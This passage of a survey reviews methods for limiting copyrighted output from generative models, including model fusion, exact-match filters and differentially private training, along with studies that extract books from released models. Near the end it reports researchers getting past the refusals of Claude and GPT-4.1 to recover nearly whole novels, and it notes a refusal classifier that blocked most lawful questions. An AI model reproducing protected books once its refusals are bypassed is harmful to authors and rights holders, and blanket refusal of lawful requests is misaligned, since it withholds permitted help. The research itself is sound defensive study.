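The paper gives no quality score for the filtered model. The same kind of network trained on plain CIFAR-10 had an FID of 3.28 (FID compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better). Filtering can hardly have hurt quality, though, because the filter accepted 96.5 percent of samples and the rejected pictures were copies. The filtered model is therefore within 3.5 percent of the unfiltered model p in total variation distance.

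A k of 500 guarantees nothing for the 166-bit coat passage, but it can still give a useful bound for pictures, which carry more information. By published estimates, a CIFAR-10 photograph has a surprisal of about 7,680 bits, so the chance of reproducing one exactly stays below 2^-7000. That bound covers only identical copies. A court would also object to a copy with slightly shifted colours, and Vyas and colleagues do not estimate the total probability of such near copies. The clean gap between the humps also results partly from the experiment's design. In a real training set, works recur any number of times, so memorization would vary by degree and there might be no gap in which to put the threshold.

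For text, Vyas, Kakade and Barak trained pairs of small language models on separate parts of C4, a collection of web pages, and used CP-Δ to combine each pair one token at a time. This slightly lowered cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. For models with 350 million weights, the loss fell from 3.20 to 3.16 when CP-Δ used the minimum of the two models' probabilities and to 3.13 when it used their geometric mean. For models with 125 million weights, it fell from 3.87 to 3.78 and 3.70. Averaging two models often improves prediction. Like the proof about CP-Δ's quality, the experiment compares CP-Δ only with models trained on part of the data.

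With the minimum, the average k_x per token was 7 percent of the entropy (the model's uncertainty about the next token) for the larger pair and 13 percent for the smaller. If 7 percent held for the coat passage, its total k would be about 12 bits, and its probability would be below about 3 × 10^-47. But the average comes from random stretches of web text, most of which neither model is likely to have memorized. For a 50-word passage that one model recites almost perfectly and the other has never seen, the minimum gives a total k of about 165 bits, and the bound excludes almost nothing. Vyas and colleagues did not look for copied text in this experiment.

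### Weights that depend on the text so far

Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, tried to remove this weakness with an algorithm called CP-Fuse. Like the geometric-mean version of CP-Δ, it raises the two models' probabilities for each candidate token to some power and multiplies them. CP-Δ always uses the power one half for both models, whereas CP-Fuse chooses new powers for each token by grid search. It picks those that minimise the larger of the two KL divergences, calculated over the text so far as well as the next token. The model that gives the text so far a higher probability therefore has less influence over the next token. Abad and colleagues prove that either both models give the extended text the same average log-probability, or the next token comes entirely from the model with the lower average.

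In the coat passage, suppose again that q₁ gives each of the novelist's words a probability of 0.999 and q₂ gives it 0.1, and that both divide the rest among other words in the same proportions. With equal powers, the novelist's word has a probability of 91 percent at every step, and the whole passage appears about once in 93 attempts. CP-Fuse gives the first word 75 percent. If that word appears, q₁ has given the text so far a higher probability than q₂ has, so CP-Fuse shifts toward q₂ and gives the second word 49 percent and the third 24 percent. From the fourth word on, it uses q₂ alone, at 10 percent per word. The whole passage has a probability of about 9 × 10^-49, nearly as low as for a model that never saw the novel.

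To test this, Abad and colleagues split each dataset into two sets of 3,000 items and fine-tuned a separate model with 7 billion weights on each set. They made 50 passes over the data, enough for the models to reproduce much of it, and then prompted the models with the openings of training items. The table gives the length of exact copying in characters, averaged over the 5 percent of answers with the most copying, with a range for the two sets. The last columns give the share of problems solved in APPS, a set of programming tasks, and a language model's rating of new stories from 1 to 5.

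| Method | Python code | Maths abstracts | Stories | APPS solved | Story fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1,394–1,470 | 1,398–1,571 | 1,142–1,316 | 42–43% | 2.16–2.17 |
| Model that never saw the item | 43–45 | 31–42 | 23–26 | as above | as above |
| Instruction not to copy | 1,361–1,373 | 1,005–1,023 | 1,092–1,118 | 41% | 2.00 |
| Filter for exact matches (MemFree) | 157–165 | 99–111 | 59–64 | 32% | 1.70 |
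| CP-Δ, equal powers | 273–285 | 163–342 | 31–37 | 45% | 2.15 |
| CP-Fuse | 68–70 | 49–56 | 26–28 | 47% | 2.17 |

For stories, CP-Fuse copied hardly more than a model that had never seen them. For code and abstracts, it copied a little more than such a model, but at most a twentieth as much as the unprotected models. JPlag, a plagiarism detector for code, scored CP-Fuse's programs 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those of equal-power CP-Δ 0.99 or more. Including more of the original story in the prompt barely helped to extract the rest.

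The quality comparison can't show whether CP-Fuse would worsen the output of a model that writes well. The unprotected models scored only 2.17 out of 5 for fluency, possibly because 50 training passes over 3,000 items had damaged them.

### When both halves contain the passage

CP-Fuse assumes that no protected text appears in both halves of the data. Prashant, Ponkshe and Salimi (2025) tested this assumption in *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLMs*. They fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on short stories, again for 50 passes, and it reproduced 83 percent of the test passages exactly. CP-Fuse cut this to zero when the two halves were separate, but only to 49 percent when they shared part of their data. On maths abstracts, the rates were 94 percent without protection, 0.1 percent with separate halves and 47 percent with overlapping halves. If both models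 have memorized a passage, neither gives it a much higher probability than the other, so CP-Fuse does not adjust their weights to suppress it.

Famous text is the most likely to appear in both models' training data. Prashant and colleagues also tested Pythia 6.9B, a released model, on 184 passages it was known to have memorized. Alone, it completed 65 percent of them exactly. Fused with a smaller Pythia model, it still completed 29 percent exactly.

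Their results on quality also differ from those of Abad and colleagues. In their test, CP-Fuse had a loss of about 9.4 on unseen stories, compared with 6.7 without protection. The two results are compatible, because loss measures how well the system predicts other people's writing, while Abad and colleagues measured how its own writing reads.

Their alternative, TokenSwap, needs no split data. It replaces the large model's probabilities for 110 common grammatical words, such as "the" and "in", with those of a very small model, rescaled to the same total. A small model has memorized little. The 110 words make up about 23 percent of ordinary text and about 12 words of the coat passage. If the small model picks the right word 30 percent of the time and the large model reproduces everything else perfectly, TokenSwap generates the whole passage about once in 2 million attempts.

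On Pythia's memorized passages, TokenSwap reduced exact completions from 65 to 6 percent, and the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice tests stayed within a percentage point. But the method is not near access-free, because the other 38 words of the coat passage keep their full probability. A text with "the coat" where the novelist wrote "his coat" would not count as an exact match, but a jury would probably still consider it her passage.

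### A single licensed model

Anchored Decoding, by He and colleagues, keeps a formal budget without splitting the training data into separate halves. It combines a safe model, trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, with any stronger model. At each token, it uses the distribution closest to the strong model's that stays within a KL budget of the safe model's. Any budget left unused on easy tokens carries over to later ones.

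He and colleagues found that copying clusters at the start of an answer, so they also count the prompt against the answer's allowance for departing from the safe model. If the strong model assigns some of the prompt's words a much higher probability than the safe model does, as it would with the opening of a famous novel, the allowance starts below zero and the answer follows the safe model until the allowance is no longer negative. Removing this adjustment worsened the trade-off between copying and quality.

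They tested it on models as released, with passages from 16 novels still under US copyright, and combined six measures of copying into one score that puts the strong model at 0 percent and the safe model at 100 percent. They then compared the best quality each method reached while scoring at least 75 percent. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 70B, with a purpose-built safe model of 1.8 billion weights. Factuality is the share of claims in generated biographies that web searches supported.

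| Method | Factuality | Fluency (1–5) | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 0.09 | 3.0 | – |
| Filter for exact matches (MemFree) | 0.37 | 3.18 | 1.0× |
| CP-Fuse | 0.20 | 3.21 | 1.3× |
| TokenSwap | 0.44 | 3.77 | 1.3× |
| Anchored Decoding | 0.53 | 4.02 | 1.1× |

Anchored Decoding led on both measures for all six model pairs tested. The comparison puts CP-Fuse at a disadvantage, because it was designed for two equally capable models and here had to balance a strong model against a weak one. The 75 percent threshold is also fairly lenient, since a method can meet it by closing only three quarters of the gap between the strong model and the safe one.

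The formal bound does not explain the result either. He et al. tried budgets from 0.1 to 20 per token. At the largest budgets, the guarantee permits copying, and any protection comes from how the two models happen to differ. A version that limits max-KL instead of the average gave a better trade-off for fluency and a worse one for factuality, so the stronger type of guarantee need not reduce quality much.

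### Asking again

These tests measure copying per answer, but users can ask again. If each answer copies with probability p, independently, the chance of at least one copy in n answers is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Li, Shen and Kawaguchi (2023) argue in *VA3* that a protection which only makes copying unlikely will eventually fail against a persistent user, because the chance of at least one copy grows with each answer. If each answer independently has a probability p = 1 percent of being a copy, 459 answers give a 99 percent chance of at least one. The event bound can make p so small that repetition is harmless, so the important number is the rate for a single answer.

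Li and colleagues measured copying in Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They split each image collection into two separate halves, added copies of a target picture to one half until it made up 1 percent of that half, and fine-tuned a model on each half. They repeated this for five targets per collection. The model to be protected generated each picture using one of the two fine-tuned models, chosen at random. Because there is no accepted test of infringement that a computer can apply, they counted an output as a copy if its similarity to the target exceeded a threshold set separately for each target, such as the median for unprotected outputs.

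In a collection of Pokémon pictures, 47 percent of unprotected outputs counted as copies when the prompt was the target's original caption. A filter that accepted only the 5 percent of outputs with the lowest log-ratios cut the rate to 0.4 percent, and the chance of at least one copy in 100 tries was 14 percent. With 15 percent accepted, the rate was 3.3 percent and the chance in 100 tries was 40 percent. The filter did much better in a collection of ordinary web images, where even 500 tries with the caption produced no copy when it accepted 30 percent of outputs or fewer.

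The Pokémon figures don't quite fit the formula, which gives 33 percent for 100 tries at 0.4 percent per answer, not 14. The formula assumes the same p for every target, but the rates probably differed a lot between targets. If one of the five had a rate of 2 percent and the others zero, the average rate would still be 0.4 percent, but the average chance of a match in 100 tries would be about 17 percent. An average rate is therefore a poor measure of the risk to a particular artist.

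Cohen points out that Li and colleagues did not test CP-k as published. They fixed the share of outputs to accept instead of the threshold k, so the threshold varied with the prompt. If 97 of 100 outputs for some prompt are copies, a filter that must accept five will return the three originals and two copies. A fixed threshold of 20 bits would reject all 97 copies, and each answer would take about 33 draws. The CP-k theorem, as it stands, does not cover the modified version. Cohen also objects that the attacker here already knows the target and wants to copy it, so she could have put the work in her prompt.

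Cohen still calls the results strong evidence of weaknesses in CP-k, and I would give the short captions most of the credit for that.

The prompts were a few words long and contained nothing that copyright protects, so a copy that passes the filter comes from the model. As with the lookup table, a model fine-tuned on so many copies may return the target so reliably that the filter receives few other outputs.

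### What the method costs

If training compute is proportional to the amount of data, CP-k's check models together need as much compute as the main model, which doubles the total. CP-Δ and CP-Fuse avoid this, but each of their models is trained on only half the data.

Answering also takes more computation. CP-k makes 1/ν draws per answer on average, and each draw requires a probability from the main model and from every check model. With two check models and the 96.5 percent acceptance rate of the CIFAR-10 test, CP-k needs about 3.1 probability computations per answer. At a 5 percent acceptance rate it needs 60. With the 100 check models required for a passage quoted in 99 places, each draw takes 101 computations. The user also sees nothing until a complete answer has passed.

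Fusing models token by token requires no redrawing, so the slowdown depends on the size of the second model. Anchored Decoding ran only 1.1 times slower than the main model alone because its safe model was one fortieth the size of the main one.

Measuring the k that a system achieves also takes a lot of computation. Chen, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement*, note that an exact check has to cover every possible output. For an answer of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 10^300 texts. They propose instead to estimate the KL version of k by sampling answers and averaging the log-ratios. But rare copying barely changes the average. If the model produces the coat passage once in 1,000 answers, that adds only 0.16 bits, and a sample of 100 answers would miss it nine times in ten.

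Chen and colleagues report that the guarantees Vyas and colleagues obtained have budgets between 10 and 1,000. They doubt that near access-freeness with such loose budgets has a clear advantage over differential privacy, which implies near access-freeness. They also found private training costly, and concluded that it is difficult to measure substantial similarity with near access-freeness.

### Filters for exact matches

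According to Chen and colleagues, most large language model services already filter outputs in some form. MemFree, a filter by Daphne Ippolito and colleagues, keeps a list of every run of a set length, for example ten tokens, in the protected texts. Whenever the next token would complete a listed run, the model must generate a different token. MemFree needs no second model and adds almost no delay. It guarantees that no listed run appears in the output, but it gives no bound on the chance of generating a similar text.

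If each word of the coat passage counts as one token, the filter lets a model write nine of the novelist's words, change the tenth, and repeat, so that 45 of the 50 words match. Abad and colleagues saw this kind of evasion in their experiments, where models often got past the filter by adding a space or misspelling a word. JPlag rated the filtered code 0.96 or higher, so it detected almost as much copying as before filtering.

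The forced changes can also break a program, for example by renaming a variable, and the share of APPS problems solved fell from 42 or 43 percent to 32 percent. He and colleagues tried blocking runs of three to ten tokens, but the filter reached their 75 percent threshold for only one of the six pairs of models. A filter also protects only the works on its list.

Other defences without a proof aim to prevent more than word-for-word copying. Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (*CopyShield*, 2026) compared three of them on Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning it on five public-domain novels, including *Dracula*. They prompted the model with 200 passages and measured how much of the true continuation it reproduced word for word. Without protection, the average was 26 percent.

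Contrastive decoding, which subtracts the scores of a small model trained on the same novels, only reduced verbatim copying to about 20 percent. Training the model to prefer refusals reduced it to 0.2 percent, but 58 percent of the model's answers to factual questions then fell into repetitive loops (10 to 14 percent with a different base model, Mistral 7B). The remaining method, which uses a classifier to read the model's internal activations and refuse before the model writes anything, reduced verbatim copying to 3 percent.

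Alshehyari and colleagues also asked 200 questions about events in the novels, such as Jonathan Harker's first meeting with Dracula, and flagged answers whose meaning was unusually close to the original passage. With the classifier, they flagged only one answer, but the classifier had blocked 84 percent of the questions, many of which would have produced lawful summaries. In calibration, it also wrongly flagged 11 percent of plain factual questions, such as who Jonathan Harker is. The researchers describe suppressing non-literal copying without such broad refusals as an open problem.

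## Experiments on differentially private training and its cost in capability

Most of the methods tested above act on a model's answers, so a memorized novel stays in the weights. Differentially private training limits what gets into the weights, but it requires adding noise at every training step. Researchers have measured how much this noise reduces capability in models trained privately from scratch and in existing models fine-tuned privately.

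### A private model from scratch

Google trained VaultGemma, a differentially private model with a billion weights and ε ≤ 2 per sequence of 1,024 tokens, on the same mixture of data as its ordinary Gemma 2 models. When Google released it in September 2025, it was the largest open model trained from the start with differential privacy.

*VaultGemma* compares Google's differentially private model of the same name with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of about the same size, and with GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights. The table gives each model's percentage of correct answers on four of the tests, along with the score from random guessing.

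| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 | about 25 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 | 25 |
| Questions about social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – | 33 |
| Trivia without answer options (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 | about 0 |

Google's announcement of *VaultGemma* concludes that private training now gives roughly the quality that ordinary training gave five years earlier. VaultGemma's science score fits that description, but the model is clearly worse than GPT-2 at continuing passages. It trails Gemma 3 most in trivia, where it answers little more than a quarter as many questions. Some of the gap may come from Gemma 3's newer design rather than from private training, because VaultGemma follows the Gemma 2 recipe.

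To test for memorization, the team ran the prefix test on about a million training samples, counting exact continuations and those within an edit distance of 10 percent. Every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some of its training text, and VaultGemma reproduced none. With none found in a million samples, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a million, or nearly 40,000 of the 13 billion training sequences. In a footnote, the team is careful not to say that a model that memorizes text "contains" a copy of it, the point on which Cooper and Grimmelmann disagree with Haviv and colleagues.

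### Why large batches help

Private training adds noise once per step to the sum of the clipped gradients, then divides by the batch size. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls the noise level after this division the noise-batch ratio and uses it to predict how well a private model will learn.

VaultGemma's training illustrates why the ratio of noise to batch size matters. The noise on each weight had a standard deviation of 0.61, in units of the clipping threshold, and averaging over a batch of 518,000 sequences reduced that to 1.2 × 10^-6. Across a billion weights, the noise forms a random vector of length 0.04. The averaged gradient has a length of at most 1, and usually much less, so the useful part of the update can still be distinguished from the noise. With the same noise and a batch of 1,024 sequences, the random vector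 would have a length of 19, and the update would be almost entirely noise.

A larger batch, however, requires the developer to compute more gradients. Each sequence also takes part in more steps, so the developer must add more noise to keep the same ε. Eventually the extra noise cancels the gain.

To find the best compromise, McKenna and colleagues trained versions of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, with between 4.5 million and 778 million weights and 18 levels of noise. They used batches of 1,024 sequences, then calculated the ε that each noise level would give for other batch sizes and amounts of data. They found that more computation, more data and a larger ε help most when they increase together. With 100 million training sequences and ε = 1, the loss stops improving at about 10^20 arithmetic operations, with a model of 114 million weights, whereas in ordinary training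 more computation continues to help. An updated version of these scaling laws predicted VaultGemma's final loss to within 1 percent.

The best private model for a given amount of computation is usually at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one. VaultGemma, which has one billion weights, is an extreme case. Its training processed 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, which took about 3 × 10^23 operations by the standard approximation of six operations per weight per token. Ordinary training with the same computation, at the usually recommended 20 tokens per weight, would have produced a model with about 50 billion weights. Comparing VaultGemma only with other one-billion-weight models therefore understates how much capability Google gave up.

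A developer can't recover much of the lost capability by accepting a weak guarantee. At ε = 1,000, the formal guarantee provides no meaningful protection against membership inference, but McKenna and colleagues found that the best number of tokens per weight was still closer to its value at ε = 1 than to its value in ordinary training.

### Why rare content suffers most

Each sequence enters about four of VaultGemma's 100,000 training steps and can move the summed gradient by at most 1 in each, so its total contribution in any direction is at most about 4. The noise in that direction accumulates like a random walk, to about 0.61 × √100,000, or 194. Around 50 sequences would have to push in the same direction to match the noise, and the model would probably need several times as many to learn the content reliably. This calculation ignores the changing step size and the way later steps correct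 earlier errors, but it shows why the number of sequences that share the same content matters so much.

Google similarly says that VaultGemma essentially can't supply a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. Noise therefore removes rare facts along with rare passages, even though copyright doesn't protect facts.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tested how often a fact must appear in the training data for a model to learn it. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, for 15 passes over the data. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times per pass. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts,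 even those it had seen 900 times.

Those thresholds would probably be lower in a much larger training run. Ramesh and colleagues needed noise of 0.5 to 0.7 to reach ε between 13 and 30. With about the same noise, Google reached ε = 2 for VaultGemma because its dataset was so large. Ramesh and colleagues also used only five facts at each frequency.

Their tests of finished models support the same conclusion. They asked each model to write Wikipedia articles on various topics and used an automated checker to measure the share of claims that the real article supported. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5 percent and Gemma 3 1B scored 50.4 percent. GPT-2 scored 39.1 percent, even though it is older than the articles and VaultGemma's training data probably included them. On AI topics, VaultGemma scored 43.2 percent, Gemma 3 scored 51.9 percent and GPT-2 scored 27.7 percent. Gemma 2 2B,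 which has twice as many weights as VaultGemma but used the same data mixture, scored about 50 percent on both sets of topics.

Private fine-tuning also lost most of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles, including the test articles. On AI topics, ordinary fine-tuning raised the score from 32.9 to 37.7 percent. Private fine-tuning raised it to only 33.8 percent with ε = 16. With ε = 8 the score fell to 31.6 percent, though that drop from the starting score could be due to chance. On science topics, the gain was 4.0 points without privacy and about 1.5 points at either ε. Private fine-tuning did not affect what the model had learned in its original training.

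The private models wrote false claims in place of what they had failed to learn, apparently because noise spreads probability over more candidate words, some of them wrong. Human annotators confirmed the pattern in a smaller sample. Among the more accurate articles, they found that the source supported 54 percent of the claims without private training and 32 percent at ε = 16.

### Private fine-tuning against CP-k

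Saha and colleagues compared private training with CP-k, the filter that rejects suspicious answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on abstracts of mathematics papers and on short stories, and the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Pokémon pictures and on general web images. Each training set had 1,000 items. For private training, they used ε from 5 to 50 and δ = 10^-5.

They first ran a membership test. The table shows what percentage of the training items it detected when it wrongly flagged 1 percent of the other items. Random guessing would also detect 1 percent of the training items.

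| Training | Proven limit | Abstracts | Stories | Pokémon | Web images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | none | 85% | 83% | 71% | 4% |
| CP-k, 25% of answers accepted | none | 83% | 68% | 79% | 11% |
| Private, ε = 50 | practically none | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Private, ε = 5 | 99.3% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.8% |

With private training, the test did little better than guessing. Tightening CP-k had no consistent effect on detection. As the share of accepted answers fell from 75 to 50 to 25 percent, detection fell from 78 to 70 to 68 percent on the stories but rose from 74 to 76 to 79 percent on the Pokémon pictures.

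The comparison is a little unfair to CP-k, which is meant to stop copied answers, not to hide what the developer trained on. Like Li and colleagues, Saha and colleagues also fixed the share of answers to accept instead of the threshold, so the published guarantee doesn't directly apply.

In their other attack, they tried to rebuild a training item. They prompted the model with the item's title or caption, generated ten answers, and compared the one that looked most like training data with the original. Private training made this much less successful on all four collections. CP-k didn't help for images. For text, its strictest setting reduced the success rate somewhat but didn't prevent reconstruction. Abstracts were much easier to rebuild than stories, perhaps because they follow a more rigid pattern. Pixel-by-pixel comparison showed little reconstruction from any of the image models, and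 differences between the models appeared mainly under measures designed to match human perception.

The loss of quality seems small:

| Measure | No protection | CP-k, 25% accepted | Private, ε = 50 | Private, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency of stories | 3.86 | 4.24 | 3.87 | 3.58 |
| Fluency of abstracts | 3.07 | 3.07 | 3.00 | 3.01 |
| Image quality, Pokémon | 0.812 | 0.799 | 0.756 | 0.729 |
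| Image quality, web images | 0.653 | 0.649 | 0.599 | 0.589 |

The scores vary a lot between individual outputs. The fluency ratings for stories have a standard deviation of about 1.5, which is about five times the drop from 3.86 to 3.58.

These tests can't show how much the private models learned, however. Llama 2 was fluent before fine-tuning, so a model that learned nothing from the 1,000 stories would still score well. Saha and colleagues don't report scores for the original Llama 2, which would have settled the question. The private models' text was also far more predictable to another language model, and Saha and colleagues suggest that private training removed specific detail. That explanation is plausible, because Ramesh and colleagues found factual losses at similar values of ε. They also warn that a model can do better on predictability and worse on facts.

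The training runs differed in repetition as well as noise. The ordinary Llama model was trained on each item 25 times and the private one 10 times. For the image models, the counts were 50 and 25. Some of the protection may therefore come from less repetition. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) has a cleaner design. It compares ordinary training, training with clipped gradients but no noise, and fully private training, and keeps the other conditions the same.

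### Proven and measured protection

At ε = 50, the factor e^ε is about 5 × 10^21, so the proven upper limit on the rate of detecting training items is too close to 100 percent to rule anything out. The best test that Saha and colleagues ran detected only about 2 percent. Even at ε = 5, the limit is 99.3 percent, and the measured rate was about 1 percent.

Part of the gap between the proven limit and the measured rate arises because the limit allows for an attacker who knows far more than any real one. The limit also has to hold for the most exposed item in any dataset, whereas the experiment averages over ordinary abstracts and pictures. Nobody knows how much of the gap a better attack would close. Such an attack could raise the measured rate without any change to the model, but the proven limit would stay the same.

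Even at ε = 50, the theory limits the reconstruction of long passages. An attacker who knows only the ideas of the coat passage has a tiny chance of guessing its wording blind. Multiplying that chance by e^50, about 5 × 10^21, still gives a negligible number, so the bound on her success is practically δ, or one in 100,000. McKenna and colleagues note that earlier work found even ε above 1,000 effective against reconstruction attacks.

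Cohen's theorem for blameless users gives a different result for the same settings. Suppose the 1,000 training items come from 1,000 different copyrighted works, the dataset is golden, and the user's chance of copying in the clean room is 10^-9. At ε = 5, her chance of copying anything is at most about 1 percent, and nearly all of that bound comes from δ. At ε = 50, the bound is far above 100 percent, so it guarantees nothing.

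Going from ε = 50 to ε = 5 therefore added little protection that Saha and colleagues could measure, while fluency on stories fell from 3.87 to 3.58. A developer who relied on tests alone would probably choose ε = 50, but one who wanted the theorem to cover her users would have to accept the lower quality and obtain golden data.

### Private training as a route to near access-freeness

Differential privacy implies near access-freeness, so a developer could use it to get a bound on k that holds for every prompt. Chen and colleagues compared private training with CP-Δ on a next-word predictor with 4 million weights, trained on posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow. They treated all of one user's posts as a single item.

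CP-Δ performed about as well as a single model trained on all the data. Its loss on unseen text was 3.50, compared with 3.45 for the single model, and it predicted the next word correctly 22.6 percent of the time, compared with 22.2 percent. Chen and colleagues concluded that private training, by contrast, "costs significantly" when a developer uses it to achieve near access-freeness.

The researchers acknowledge that their model was tiny and of an old type, so the size of the capability loss is a poor guide to current systems. The scaling laws still support the conclusion, though. The budgets of 10 to 1,000 bits in the original near access-freeness experiments correspond to ε of roughly 7 to 700. McKenna and colleagues found that noise still changes training a lot at ε = 1,000, which is looser than any of those budgets.

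With CP-k, by contrast, lowering the threshold did not reliably lower k. At a threshold of 1, most prompts still had a k above 1 because of the penalty for rejected answers. Chen and colleagues could reduce the estimated k by raising the sampling temperature, but this makes the text less coherent because the model chooses less likely words more often. They suggest blending in a privately trained model as another source of randomness but did not test this.

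Chen and colleagues think retrieval might be easier to control, though they ran no experiment on this. A retrieval system looks up documents in a database when it answers, instead of relying only on what training stored in the weights. The developer can see which documents the system used, license them, or delete one without retraining. Retrieval doesn't prevent copying by itself, because it gives the protected text directly to the model. It makes the source of a copy much easier to find, but the developer would still need a filter, a licence or a rule about credit. The underlying model also needs its own training data, which could contain the same protected text.

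### What golden data would cost

The medium-sized golden datasets that Cohen considers feasible might be expensive. If software could rule out all but one in 10,000 of the 200 million pairs in a dataset of 20,000 items, a specialist would have 20,000 pairs left to review. At 15 minutes each, the review would take roughly 5,000 hours and cost $500,000 at $100 an hour. The true figure could be much higher, because software can't reliably spot shared characters and the specialist would have to review more pairs.

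Commissioning new work, which Cohen also suggests, avoids most of these comparisons. At $100 per item, 20,000 items would cost $2 million, and the developer would have to trust the writers not to borrow from existing work.

None of this works at the scale of pretraining. VaultGemma's training data has about 13 billion sequences. Spending one minute on each, without comparing it to any other, would take more than 200 million hours, or about 100,000 people working for a year. VaultGemma took the full loss in capability from private training without getting Cohen's guarantee, because its dataset is far from golden.

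Private training also needs large datasets, but each item added to golden data makes it harder to check for shared expression. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-weight model well at ε of about 10 would take data from a billion people. Cohen expects private fine-tuning to work well on tens of thousands of items. Results from Ramesh and colleagues, who used about 20,000 articles, suggest that this is too optimistic for teaching a model new facts. Cohen's expectation may be reasonable for teaching a format or a tone, which noise damages less because all the items share it.

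## Extraction of copyrighted text and images from released models

Google found none of VaultGemma's training text in a million attempts to extract it. Ordinary models lack VaultGemma's formal privacy guarantee, and researchers have recovered whole novels from a few of them. Those same models retain almost nothing of most other books, and ordinary users seem to receive copied text very rarely.

### Books in downloadable models

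In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 language models whose weights anyone can download. They used 200 books from Books3, a torrented collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had trained on. They drew half at random and chose the rest by hand, including famous titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

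At every tenth character of each book, they computed the probability that a model, given 50 tokens of the book, would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a stretch as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1 percent, which requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters in at least one extracted stretch.

By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B covers 96.3 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table shows how much of each book is still covered as the required chance rises. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. All three models had both books in their training data.

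| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

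Models of similar size can retain very different amounts of the same book. Llama 3.1 70B covers 49.1 percent of *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek V1 67B covers 3.9 percent and Qwen 2.5 72B covers 5.8 percent. Newer Llama models usually retain more than older ones of the same size, so the developer's training choices affect retention.

A book's fame matters at least as much. The books that the largest models memorized heavily are often bestsellers and classics, such as *1984*, whose text appears on many websites. The seven largest models, from four companies, all memorized the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain lines that websites frequently quote. For most of the 200 books, coverage is below 2 percent even in Llama 3.1 70B.

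These figures are lower bounds. For Llama 3.1 70B, measured coverage of *Beloved* rises from about 12.5 percent with 50 tokens of context to nearly 80 percent with 800. Averages are even less informative about any one author's book. The same model reproduces only about 0.6 percent of random passages from Books3, yet it has memorized practically all of *1984*. Cooper and colleagues conclude that memorization claims are poorly suited to class actions, because each author would have to show what the model memorized from their own book.

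Two controls make it unlikely that the method counts fluent guesses as memorized text. Phi 4, which its developer did not train on whole copyrighted books, returned only widely quoted text, such as verses from the King James Bible. The second control was a novel published in 2025, after Meta had trained Llama 3.1. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage in it reached a probability of 10^-15.

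Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book. The copy scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, and most of the differences were in formatting. The method involves no randomness, so repeating it produces the same text. The researchers call this an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

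### Books in commercial products

Companies that sell access to a model can train it to refuse requests for copyrighted text and filter its answers. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 on 13 books, 11 of them in copyright. They counted only stretches of at least 100 words that matched the book almost word for word and in the right order. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

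| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest stretch (words) | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers had to get around their safeguards. GPT-4.1 then stopped at the end of the first chapter, but the researchers recovered more by trying again chapter by chapter, so the refusals had hidden some of what the weights contain.

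Claude returned more than 94 percent of each of four books: *Harry Potter*, *1984*, and the public-domain novels *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most other runs recovered 10 percent of a book or less, but even a small share of a long novel can be a lot of text. Grok 3 returned 1.3 percent of *A Game of Thrones*, about 3,700 words, which is roughly twelve times as much as the magazine in *Harper & Row* quoted.

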